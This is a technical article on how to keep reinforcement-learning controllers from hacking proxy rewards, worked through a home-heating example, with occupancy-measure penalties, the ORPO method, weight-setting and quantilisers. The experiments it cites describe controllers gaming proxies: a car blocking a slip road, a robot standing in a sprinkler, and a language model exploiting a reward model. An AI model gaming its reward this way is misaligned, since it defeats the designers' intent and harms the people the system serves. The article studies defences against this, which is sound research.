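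The energy results are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the plotted quantity as average power in the caption but as average reward in the text. According to the text, the value is highest for the energy-only controller and lowest for the satisfaction-only one. This makes sense if the plot shows the energy reward, since the energy-only controller should save the most energy. If the plot showed power, that controller would have used the most. The paper does not convert the reward into a saving in kilowatt-hours or per cent.

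The mixed controllers fell between the two single-objective ones on both plots, as almost any compromise would, and choosing among the four still requires knowing how much a clash matters to the user. These results support a weaker claim than Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that considering both objectives together gives the best policy.

The results for individual appliances are more useful to a designer. For the kitchen lights, all four weightings had nearly the same clash rate, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to lights staying in one mode for long periods. They recommend controlling devices that people use regularly and that change mode often. They also ran the weighted-sum version on two more houses, where clashes again fell during training.

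### Learning from clashes without penalising them

Verma and colleagues counted clashes too, but left them out of the reward, which was the negative of the household's total power. The table of how the household moves between states restrains their controller. The controller can choose only whether to stay or move, and the table gives the probability of each state it might move to. It therefore cannot jump straight to the lowest-power state unless the household's record makes that move likely.

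In a clash, the controller recommends one state and the log shows a move to another. The program then lowers the recommended state's probability in the table, raises the probabilities of a protected set of states, and rescales the row to sum to 1. To choose the protected set, Verma and colleagues split the states into the most visited 22 per cent and the rest, and protected 30 per cent of each group. The 30 per cent figure, which they say they set arbitrarily, represents commands that the user would insist on.

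They tested the method on a million further readings, divided into 1,000 slots. Clashes over the protected states and power use both fell as the controller adapted, then levelled off before slot 800. The falling clash count is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The readings are 15 seconds apart, so a forecast that nothing will change is probably right most of the time. The count also covers the whole house, so one wrong lamp counts the same as a house with everything off.

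Verma and colleagues' main result is a 30 per cent energy saving, but they do not say exactly what they measured it against. They come closest when they say that average power was "around 200 points" without the planner, but they do not define the scale. Their table compares the 30 per cent with savings of 10.92 per cent from a paper on appliance scheduling and 21.9 per cent from one on LED lighting. Those systems controlled different equipment in different conditions, so the comparison does not show that this method is better.

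### Squares, single sides and comfort bands

The heater's count makes the controller jump from all off to exact copying as λ passes 2. Changing the shape of the penalty can remove the jump, most easily for a quantity such as temperature that varies continuously. Suppose that each degree below the usual temperature saves k per hour, and let x be the number of degrees. (A constant k is a fair approximation, since a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoors and outdoors.) The best choice of x depends on the penalty as follows:

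| Penalty | Best departure if λ is above k | Best departure if λ is below k |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: λx | 0 | As cold as the house gets |
| Squared: λx² | k/(2λ) | k/(2λ) |
| Linear outside a band: λ·max(0, x − b) | b | As cold as the house gets |
| Squared outside a band: λ·max(0, x − b)² | b + k/(2λ) | b + k/(2λ) |

(The squared entries apply until the house is as cold as it can get.)

With a linear penalty, a small rise in the energy price can move k past λ and take the controller from making no change to turning the heating off, whereas with a squared penalty the same rise lowers the temperature slightly. Squaring also discourages large departures concentrated in a short time. Four hours at one degree below usual and one hour at four degrees below have the same linear penalty, but the squared penalty is four times as large for the single colder hour. The drawback of squaring is that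 the penalty for the first fraction of a degree is nearly zero, so the controller always departs from the baseline by some amount.

A one-sided penalty, λ·max(0, x), applies only when the room is colder than usual. Compared with a two-sided penalty, it makes no difference to how far the controller lowers the temperature, but it lets the controller warm the house above the usual temperature while electricity is cheap and heat less during the expensive hours. A two-sided penalty discourages this preheating even if the user would be comfortable.

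A band of width b leaves small departures unpenalised. The controller can then use the whole band to save energy, and the temperature tends to settle at its edge. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2022), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, observed this in simulations of a data centre. Their reward penalised power use and temperatures outside a band of 18 to 27 °C, with the temperature penalty rising linearly with distance from the band. The learning algorithm with the best reward kept temperatures closer to the upper limit than a conventional rule-based controller did. It saved power but was outside the band more often. In an office building, the rule-based controller had the better reward.

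Other controllers use a penalty of the same shape. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management*, simulated a house in Texas with a battery and air conditioning. Their temperature term is zero between 19 and 24 °C and rises by 1 for each degree outside that range. The weight β multiplies the energy cost, so it works like 1/λ. As they raised β, costs fell and temperature deviations grew. With β at 0.6, the mean cost was 15.21 per cent lower than with an on/off thermostat and no battery, and 8.10 per cent lower than with the same learning method and no battery. About half of the larger saving is therefore due to the battery and is little evidence of the penalty's effect.

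More recent controllers, including the 2026 one for multi-zone homes mentioned earlier, also use a penalty that grows with each degree outside a band. Sumayli and Anubi (2025), in *Integration of Multi-Mode Preference into Home Energy Management System*, write that most related work treats discomfort as deviation from each appliance's default settings, with a fixed weight. Their own system lets the user choose how much deviation is free:

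| Mode | Indoor temperature | Time to finish a wash | Time to charge the car | Cost of the test day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default control around 23 °C | No delay | No delay | $11.81 |
| 1 | 22–24 °C | 12 hours | 6 hours | $10.22 |
| 2 | 21–25 °C | 24 hours | 12 hours | $8.91 |

The reward is −5 for each degree outside the temperature band. Inside the band, it is (z − ρ)·p, where p is the power that the heating and cooling system uses, ρ is the current electricity price and z is the average forecast price over the next few hours. Unlike a plain energy proxy, this gives a positive reward for using power when the current price is below the forecast average. Leaving the system off earns zero, so it is no longer automatically the best choice inside the band.

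The controller receives a mismatch penalty of −0.1 whenever its command for an appliance or the car differs from what a backup rule carries out. The rule starts an appliance if its window is about to close, so the penalty measures disagreement with the schedule's limits and not with the user's habits.

Mode 2 cut the day's cost by about 25 per cent compared with mode 0. An optimiser that knew all prices and demands in advance reached $8.69, only slightly less than mode 2. The result comes from one simulated day, and the study did not survey occupants about whether they would accept the wider limits. Although mode 2 gave the controller more freedom than mode 1, the washing machine cost 19 cents to run instead of 17, because the longer window had a higher average price and the controller started the wash earlier, at a more expensive time.

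### Making the count depend on whether anyone is home

Changing the penalty's shape in any of three ways does not fully fix the heater's count. Squaring each hour's mismatch has no effect, because the heater is either on or off, so the mismatch is always 0 or 1 and squaring leaves it unchanged. A one-sided count, which ignores extra heating, also changes nothing because the energy cost already deters extra heating. A free allowance of 25 per cent of hours would let the controller remove exactly as many hours as the user wastes, but it would not identify which hours those are.

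Squaring the difference in each context's heating share looks more promising:

d = 0.5·(h − 0.96)² + 0.5·(a − 0.5)²

For λ above 2, the best policy lowers both shares by 1/λ. With λ = 4, for example, the controller heats 71 per cent of occupied hours and 25 per cent of empty ones. Squaring removes the abrupt jump and limits the size of the departure, but the cuts fall equally on useful and wasted heating. If both shares fall by δ, the user loses 1.5δ in comfort and gains δ from reduced waste, so the true reward is −0.56 − 0.5δ. At every finite λ, this is worse than copying the user.

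A direct fix is to use a different weight in each context. If the penalty for removing an hour of heating is 3 when someone is home and 1 when the house is empty, the controller keeps the heating that the user ran while at home and stops heating the empty house. Any other pair of weights has the same effect if the first is above 2 and the second is below it. The true reward rises to −0.06. The remaining loss comes from the 2 per cent of hours that the user spent at home in the cold, which the controller copies because the log contains no reason to change them.

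Kaplar and colleagues use a similar method based on the time of day. Their reward adds a benefit for each unit of energy a device uses and subtracts the price of energy from the grid. From 5 pm to 8 am, they set the benefit of air conditioning above the peak electricity price, so that running it is always worthwhile. From 8 am to 5 pm, when the residents do not care, the benefit is lower. As with the heater, one value is above the cost of energy and the other is below it.

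The simulated system, using the better of two learning algorithms, cost €152 for a week in January, €44 in June and €129 in October. The simulation compared the algorithms with each other, not with an uncontrolled house. Another weakness is that the formula makes benefit proportional to energy used, so a device that draws more power in a "high" hour scores better even if the room is already comfortable.

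Context weights also require somebody to know when each service matters, which the penalty was supposed to avoid. Kaplar and colleagues acknowledge that setting the values by hand is laborious and can introduce bias, and they hope to learn household habits instead.

The heater's log can supply such weights if the designer changes what the count compares. Instead of comparing shares, the program can draw an action at random from the base policy each hour and check whether the controller's action matches it. If the user heats with probability p in some context and the controller heats with probability q, the expected number of mismatches per hour is

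p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p − q(2p − 1)

Heating for the whole hour rather than not at all therefore reduces the penalty by λ(2p − 1). When someone is home, p is 0.96 and the reduction is 0.92λ. When the house is empty, p is 0.5 and the reduction is zero, because either action is equally likely to match the user's behaviour. The energy used for heating still lowers the reward by 2, so for any λ above 2.17 the controller heats exactly when someone is home, and its true reward is 0. Counting clashes with recorded data has the same effect when the controller cannot see the log entry in advance.

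This works because the user's good habit is more consistent than the bad one. If the user left the heater on after 60 per cent of departures, the reduction in the empty house would be 0.2λ. The controller would heat the house once λ passed 10, so the designer would need a λ between 2.17 and 10. If the user left the heater on after 96 per cent of departures, no λ would separate the two contexts.

Under most deviation measures, an exact copy of the user's behaviour has zero deviation, but this is also not true when counting mismatches. A controller that acts at random with the same probabilities as the user mismatches in about 29 per cent of hours, more than the 27 per cent for heating exactly when someone is home. A large λ therefore makes the controller always take the user's most likely action in each context, rather than reproduce the user's habits. That corrects the few cold hours in this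 log, but a user who deliberately leaves the heater off one evening in ten to air the room would find it on every evening.

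## Comparing whole patterns of behaviour

The measures so far take one moment or context at a time, find the difference from what the user would have done, and add up the differences. A designer can instead compare whole patterns of behaviour, meaning how the controller's hours and the user's hours each divide among all the combinations of situation and action. The designer does not have to specify which hours matter, because the penalty depends on how common each combination is in the user's record. An hour with the heater off has a large penalty if the user is at home, because such hours are rare in the record, and a small one if the user is away, because they are common.

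### Penalising an action by how rare it is

The occupancy measure μ describes how a policy's hours divide. It gives the share of time, discounted, that the policy spends in situation s while taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

The last factor is 1 in steps where the policy is in that situation and takes that action, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the household's routine stays the same, discounting has no effect, and the user's occupancy measure μ₀ consists of the four shares in the heater's log: 0.48, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.25.

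The average reward of any policy is Σ μ(s, a)·R(s, a), the sum of each combination's reward weighted by its share. The main reason to measure deviation this way is that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same true reward, even if nobody knows what it is.

Two measures of the distance between occupancy measures are common:

KL(μ‖μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · ln( μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) )

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · ( μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 )

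Both penalties average a function of the ratio μ/μ₀ over the controller's own hours. This ratio is how many times as often the controller does something as the user did. Both penalties are zero when the controller copies the user exactly.

The all-off policy spends half its hours at home with the heater off, 25 times the user's share of 0.02. It spends the other half away with the heater off, twice the user's share of 0.25. Its χ² divergence is therefore 0.5 × (25 − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 12.5. A policy that heats exactly when someone is home has a ratio of 0.50/0.48 ≈ 1.04 for being home with the heater on and 2 for being away with it off, so its divergence is 0.5 × (1.04 − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 1) ≈ 0.52.

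| Policy | Linear count | KL | χ² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| On exactly when home | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0 |
| As the user at home, off when away | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Off at home, as the user when away | 0.48 | 1.61 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| All off | 0.73 | 1.96 | 12.5 | −1.5 |

The third and fourth policies each remove heating from one context only. The linear count adds 1 for every hour of heating removed, whether or not anyone is home. The χ² divergence adds an average of 2 per hour when the controller stops heating the empty house, and 25 per hour when it stops heating the occupied one. With the χ² divergence, heating exactly when someone is home therefore scores better than both all off and copying for some values of λ, which never happens with the linear count.

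KL also separates the policies, but less sharply. The gap between the two measures widens as the user's behaviour becomes more consistent, because χ² grows in proportion to the ratio and KL grows with its logarithm. If the user had been at home in the cold for only one logged hour in a thousand, with the difference added to the warm hours, the χ² divergence of the all-off policy would rise from 12.5 to 250, while its KL divergence would rise from 1.96 to 3.45.

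### Where the weights come from

For the heater, χ² is a weighted version of the squared difference in heating shares that failed earlier. With h and a again standing for the shares of occupied and empty hours that the controller heats,

χ² = 0.5·(h − 0.96)² / 0.0384 + 0.5·(a − 0.5)² / 0.25

Each denominator is p(1 − p), the variance of the user's choice, where p is how often the user heats in that context. The variance is small when the user nearly always does the same thing, so a gap of a given size counts 6.5 times as much when someone is home as when the house is empty.

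If the designer subtracts χ² with λ = 1, the best policy heats 92 per cent of occupied hours and 25 per cent of empty ones. It halves the waste but also cuts heating at home by about four percentage points, and its true reward is −0.37. Under the unweighted squares, every departure from the user's habits makes the user worse off.

Like counting random mismatches, these weights protect warmth more than waste only while the user's good habit is more consistent than the bad one. The result also depends heavily on the frequencies of the rarest entries in the log, which are the hardest to estimate. In a 30-day log, 2 per cent of hours is about 14 hours. If the user happened to be cold for 11 or 18 hours instead, the divergence of all off would be about 16 or 10, rather than 12.5.

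### When a reward counts as a proxy

Why should staying close to the user's record protect things that the proxy leaves out? Laidlaw and colleagues answer this by first defining what a proxy is. Optimising the exact opposite of what the user wants also lowers the true reward, but nobody would call that a proxy gone wrong. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it goes along with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. So they define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero, measured over the situations and actions of a base policy:

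r = E₀[ (proxy − its mean)/σ̃ · (true − its mean)/σ ]

E₀ is an average over the base policy's occupancy measure, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under that measure. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards can differ in situations the base policy never reaches.

Reward hacking has the same meaning as before, with the base policy's true reward as the threshold. This threshold is sensible because a designer whose controller falls below it would have done better not to install one.

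In the heater's log, r is about 0.22. The average true reward was −0.22 for hours with the heater off and −0.68 for hours with it on, because the user often heated an empty house. Saving energy therefore went with pleasing the user in the log, but that pattern no longer holds when the controller switches everything off, and the average off hour falls to −1.5. The correlation also depends on the user's mistakes. If this user had never left the heater on when going out, off hours would have been slightly worse than on hours, r would have been negative, and the negative of energy used would not count as a proxy for this user.

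### A lower bound on the true reward

From these definitions, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the true reward of any policy that does only what the base policy sometimes does:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ‖μ₀) ) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The terms work as follows:

- The left side is what the user cares about, in units of the true reward's ordinary variation. The designer can't compute it.
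- The first term in the brackets is the improvement by the proxy, which the designer can measure.
- The second term is the largest part of that improvement that could be false. It grows with the distance from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.
- The factor 1/r seems to promise more from a worse proxy, but it doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right side can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which falls towards zero as r does.

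The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, and it has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can change the average of any quantity by at most √(variance × χ²). The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

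This gives a penalty of the form used throughout, with √χ² as the deviation measure and λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). If a policy's penalised score is higher than the base policy's, its true reward is higher too.

The guarantee is conservative. For heating exactly when someone is home, the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 0.78, but it actually rises by 0.56. For keeping the heating off, the bound allows a fall of 7.6, and the actual fall is 0.94. No policy for this heater has a bound above zero, so a designer who maximises the bound gets an exact copy of the user, which is safe but leaves all the waste in place. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of correlation between 0 and 1, even when some policy would improve both rewards. They also prove that, at any such level, maximising the bound can instead produce the best policy. A designer therefore can't tell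 from their theory whether the penalty will allow any improvement, and Laidlaw and colleagues rely on experiments to find out.

Requiring the policy to do only what the base policy sometimes does is a strong condition. If μ₀ is zero somewhere that μ is not, the ratio and χ² are both infinite. If the user had never sat at home in the cold, the all-off policy would have an infinite penalty at any λ above zero, which is what the designer wants. But if the user has never run the washing machine at three in the morning, a controller that runs it then to use cheap night-time electricity gets the same infinite penalty. The record does not distinguish what the user avoided from what the user never thought of or could not conveniently do.

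### Small changes in action, large changes in state

An occupancy measure is harder to work with than a policy because it depends on how the world responds. Engineers who train language models usually use a simpler measure, the action-distribution divergence. It compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in a situation, then averages the result over the situations the controller visits.

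The two approaches give identical numbers for the heater because it has no influence on whether someone is home. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the same is true of a language model trained to give one response to one prompt, since the response does not affect which prompt comes next. In most other settings, actions affect later situations, and the two approaches can give very different numbers.

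Suppose the controller tracks indoor temperature instead of occupancy. The house warms by half a degree in an hour with the heater on and cools by half a degree in an hour with it off. The temperature always stays between 10 and 20 °C. At every temperature, the user has the heater on in 55 per cent of hours and the controller has it on in 45 per cent.

| | User | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heating in any hour | 55% | 45% |
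| Average temperature in the long run | 17.9 °C | 12.1 °C |
| Share of time at 10 °C | 0.3% | 18% |

The χ² divergence is only 0.04 when measured on actions, because in any single hour the controller behaves almost as the user would. It is about 22 when measured on occupancy, because the temperature tends to drift upwards in the user's house and downwards in the controller's, and after a few days they are at opposite ends of the range. (A real house loses heat more slowly as it cools, which would soften the effect.) The occupancy measure detects this difference only if the log records temperature as well as on and off.

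Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated insulin pump. The proxy reward prioritised keeping the cost of insulin low, so the controller became a little more likely to give slightly less insulin than the base policy in each situation. Its action distribution stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, includes a proof of a general upper limit on such drift. If two policies' action probabilities differ by at most D in every situation, then the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 differs between the policies by at most 2γD/(1 − γ). Here D is the total variation distance, which for an on/off heater is the difference in the chance of heating. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on D is 198. Two such averages can never differ by more than 2, so the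 inequality rules nothing out once D exceeds about one percentage point. In many environments the drift stays far below this limit, but a designer who limits only the actions has no general reason to expect that.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for action-based penalties. For any penalty in a broad family that includes KL and χ², scaled in any increasing way, and any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy has a higher penalised score than the base policy but a lower true reward.

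Their example contains a good state that the base policy leaves with a small probability at each step, and a bad state that no policy can leave. The proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. Two other states, where the proxy and true rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. The hacking policy doubles the probability of leaving the good state, say from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. This hardly changes the action distribution, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two-thirds. Whatever action penalty the designer fixes beforehand, Laidlaw and colleagues can make the original probability small enough that the hacking policy gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty.

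The result shows that no λ chosen without knowing how the environment responds can make an action penalty safe in every environment. A designer who already knew the environment could choose a λ large enough to stop this particular policy. The occupancy penalty is guaranteed to be safe without that knowledge, because its λ depends only on σ̃ and r.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

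A program can calculate χ² by counting when there are only four combinations of situation and action, but counting fails with dozens of sensors and continuous readings because almost no combination occurs twice. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the base policy's.

The network takes one situation and action and outputs a number d. Training pushes d up on samples from the controller and down on samples from the base policy. With equal numbers of both and enough training, d approaches ln(μ/μ₀), the logarithm of the ratio in the formulas above. If the controller always keeps the heater off, an hour at home with the heater off is 25 times as likely to come from the controller as from the user, so d approaches ln 25 ≈ 3.2. Averaging eᵈ − 1 over the controller's hours estimates χ².

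Their algorithm, called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two records apart.
3. Estimate χ² from its outputs.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, equal to λ/√χ² times eᵈ − 1.
5. Update the policy with a standard learning algorithm, using the adjusted rewards.

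The fourth step turns the comparison of whole patterns into a number for each hour. An action that the controller takes far more often than the user did gets a large penalty, and one that it takes less often gets a small bonus.

Because eᵈ can become enormous, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the adjustment. Training crashed when they removed the limit, but making it ten times larger or smaller changed the results very little. With the limit, the program never applies the infinite penalty prescribed by the theory in unseen situations. They also found that the discriminator's output agreed well with the exact log-ratio in the insulin simulation.

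In later work on other environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, report that policies trained with ORPO still visit situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. They attribute this to insufficient training of the discriminator, which gets only a few updates in each round. When they trained it more thoroughly, such visits became much less common. A designer could not have detected the problem from the controller's score, because a poorly trained discriminator gives a small estimate of the divergence.

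### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five simulated environments. In each, they defined a true reward, which the penalised controllers never saw during training.

- In the traffic simulation, the controller drives some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops on the slip road for good, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
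- In the pandemic simulation, the controller sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of strategies that governments used and others that researchers wrote by hand.
- In the glucose simulation, the controller is the insulin pump described above, and the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health. The base policy imitates a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's designers.
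- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10 per cent of the time.
- In the fifth environment, a language model learns to write responses that score well with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. The proxy is a small reward model and a model over 100 times larger stands in for the true reward. The base policy is the language model before this training.

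They ran each combination of penalty and weight five times with different random seeds. The figures below are median true rewards for the best weight, and higher is better. Both penalties use χ², and the occupancy penalty covers situations and actions together.

| Environment | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −2.28 | −0.93 |
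| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −12.26 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −72.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 5.86 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action | 16.37 | – |

Without a penalty, every controller did much worse than its base policy, so all five proxies are hackable by the definition above. The glucose result supports the argument about drift most clearly. The best action penalty left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the occupancy penalty closed 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a controller trained on the true reward.

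The occupancy penalty also had a large advantage in the tomato grid world, but only a small one in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In traffic, the action penalty was already a large improvement on the base policy, and an occupancy penalty that covered situations without actions did worse than it, at −2.18. KL versions of the penalties gave broadly similar results in the first three environments, but in the grid world the best occupancy penalty with KL reached only 7.07. (The grid-world controller with the χ² occupancy penalty did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column is what one training method achieved and not a true ceiling.)

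For the language model, the medians for χ² and KL are close, at 16.94 and 16.81, but the two differ more in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues had another language model compare each trained model's responses with those of the base policy. The five models trained with χ² won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons, while the five trained with KL won between 12 and 54 per cent, the lowest figure coming from a model that had hacked its reward. Five runs are too few to estimate how often KL training would lead to reward hacking.

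The pandemic results need the most caution. The occupancy penalties scored between −10.2 and −11.7, compared with −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for training on the true reward, so even the best of them closed only about a fifth of the gap. This is probably because the best lockdown policy is quite unlike anything in the base policy, so a penalty for leaving the base policy blocks most of the improvement along with the hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) covers cases where no good base policy exists. It uses the base policy only for contrast. People compare the base policy's behaviour with that of a controller trained on the proxy, and the program learns a correction to the proxy from their choices.

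The way the weights were chosen also makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried between 7 and 14 weights for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that this is impossible in practice, because a designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The occupancy penalties also had an advantage over the action penalty. Outside the language-model experiment, they were tested in four versions and the action penalty in only two, and the best of four tends to look better than the best of two. This difference probably can't explain the gap in the glucose results, but it could explain part of the gap in the traffic results.

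### Policies that no weight can separate

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a suitable weight exists at all. In four grid worlds they took a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the proxy, and an "oracle" policy trained on the true reward. They then checked whether any λ ranks the oracle above both of the others, which is the same test that the heater's linear count failed. The entries are the share of ten runs in which such a λ existed, using √χ² on occupancy measures:

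| Form of the policies | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by estimated value | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random actions | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

KL did no better overall. The difficulty arises when the oracle differs from the reference about as much as the hack does, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the hack then rules out the oracle. This problem doesn't arise with the heater because the good policy changes only what the user did inconsistently, while the hack also reverses something the user almost always did.

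The test is strict because it compares three fixed policies without training any policy with the penalty. Training with a λ that ranks the oracle below the reference may still produce an intermediate policy that improves on the reference. Opryshko and colleagues are also arguing for a rival method, which needs no reference policy. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty handled tomato watering well, and the two studies used different base policies. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy had learned from the true reward, and its random actions led it briefly into many situations. Opryshko and colleagues' reference policy had learned in a version of the task without the hack, so its record contained no examples of the hack, but it may also have contained few examples of better behaviour.

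## Setting the weight of the penalty

Even with a deviation measure that distinguishes wasted heating from useful warmth, the designer must still choose how heavily to penalise deviation. The penalty weight λ sets how much proxy reward the controller must gain to justify a given departure from the user's habits. Neither extreme helps the heater's user, because the controller leaves everything off when λ = 0 and repeats every wasteful hour when λ is very large.

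A value of λ can only be interpreted if we know the units of the measure it multiplies. The heater's threshold of λ = 2 applies when departure is measured as a linear count of hours. With √χ², the measure in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, all the interesting values of λ are below 1.

### The useful range for the heater

The penalised score is the proxy reward minus λ√χ²:

| Policy | Proxy reward | √χ² | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.87 |
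|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | −1.46 | 0 | −1.46 | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| On exactly when home | −1.0 | 0.72 | −1.22 | −1.36 | −1.63 |
| All off | 0 | 3.54 | −1.06 | −1.77 | −3.08 |

Heating exactly when someone is home gains 0.46 over copying, at a distance of 0.72, so it beats copying when λ is below 0.46/0.72 ≈ 0.64. Switching everything off gains another 1.0 but adds 2.81 to the distance, so it loses to the first policy when λ is above 1.0/2.81 ≈ 0.36. Any weight between 0.36 and 0.64 therefore makes the policy the user would prefer score highest.

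The last column sets the weight to σ̃√(1 − r²), which comes from a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved. For this log, the proxy's standard deviation σ̃ is 0.89 and r is 0.22, so the weight is about 0.87. At that weight, copying the user's past behaviour scores best, so the user is safe but saves nothing.

A learning algorithm can also choose policies that aren't in the table. The proxy gain and √χ² both double when a departure from the user's habits doubles in size. If a small step in some direction is worthwhile, a larger step in the same direction is too, until the controller runs out of hours to cut. The most profitable direction gains 0.76 of proxy reward per unit of √χ². Above λ = 0.76 the controller therefore copies the user exactly, and just below it the controller stops heating the empty house altogether:

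| λ | Occupied hours heated | Empty hours heated | Energy saved | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 96% | 50% | 0% | −0.56 |
| 0.70 | 88% | 0% | 40% | −0.19 |
| 0.50 | 83% | 0% | 43% | −0.26 |
| 0.35 | 71% | 0% | 52% | −0.44 |
| 0.30 | 49% | 0% | 67% | −0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.5 |

The controller improves on the user's own habits for any λ between about 0.32 and 0.76. Its heating never exactly matches the hours when someone is home, because a few more cold hours always save enough energy to outweigh the penalty. The best true reward, −0.18, comes just below λ = 0.76, the point at which the saving disappears.

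This range changes with the proxy. Suppose the designer sets λ to 0.4, which is within the range, and the reward counts energy at its current price. If the price rises by half, the controller behaves as it would have at the old price with λ = 0.27 and turns the heating off permanently, even though nothing about the user has changed. A designer who includes prices in the proxy has to rescale λ whenever prices change, or express it as a multiple of σ̃, which rises with the price.

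### Limiting the deviation instead

A designer can avoid the exchange rate by fixing the total amount of deviation, ε, and maximising the proxy within it:

maximise proxy reward, subject to d(behaviour, baseline) ≤ ε

The usual way to train such a controller brings λ back as a number that the program adjusts. After each round of training, the program measures the deviation and updates the weight:

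λ ← max(0, λ + η·(d − ε))

Here η is a small step size. The weight λ rises while the controller is over the limit ε and falls while it is under. The designer chooses ε, and the program finds the λ that enforces it. If the price of electricity rises, the learned λ rises with it, and the heater's behaviour doesn't change.

For the heater, a limit is also more forgiving than a fixed weight. Any limit on √χ² up to 1.40 leaves the user no worse off than copying would. Below 0.76 the controller removes more waste as the limit rises, without the sudden jump. (The program should apply the update to χ² itself. With √χ², every limit below 0.76 leads to the same weight, at which the controller is indifferent between copying the user and not heating the empty house at all, so training may swing between the two.)

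One weakness of a limit is that the controller uses its whole allowance even if the last part saves almost nothing, whereas a controller with a fixed weight stops when further departures would save less than they add to the penalty. A limit is also hard to choose in units of χ², because people can say how many hours a week they would tolerate a change to their routine, but few could say whether a divergence of 0.5 is acceptable.

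### Sampling from the user's better choices

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that needs neither a weight nor a distance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, gives the example of a program that is told to win money on the stock market and does so even if it accidentally causes a crash. Her alternative to such a maximiser, a quantiliser, ranks the base policy's possible actions by their proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from what is left. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q approaches zero it takes the best action that the base policy ever takes.

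The heater's user leaves the heating off in 4 per cent of occupied hours and 50 per cent of empty ones. With q = 0.5, the controller chooses from the cheaper half of the user's behaviour in each context. In empty hours, that half is all "off". In occupied hours, it is 4 parts "off" to 46 parts "on", so the controller heats the house in 92 per cent of them. The true reward is −0.12, better than the √χ² penalty achieves at any weight.

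A quantiliser guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the average of any non-negative cost can rise by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody has specified that cost. Here the user's average cost from cold hours rose from 0.06 per hour before the controller arrived to 0.12 afterwards, the full factor of two that q = 0.5 permits. In effect, a quantiliser limits the largest ratio of the controller's action probabilities to the user's, while χ² penalises the average ratio.

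| Method | Settings that beat copying the user | Best true reward |
|---|---|---|
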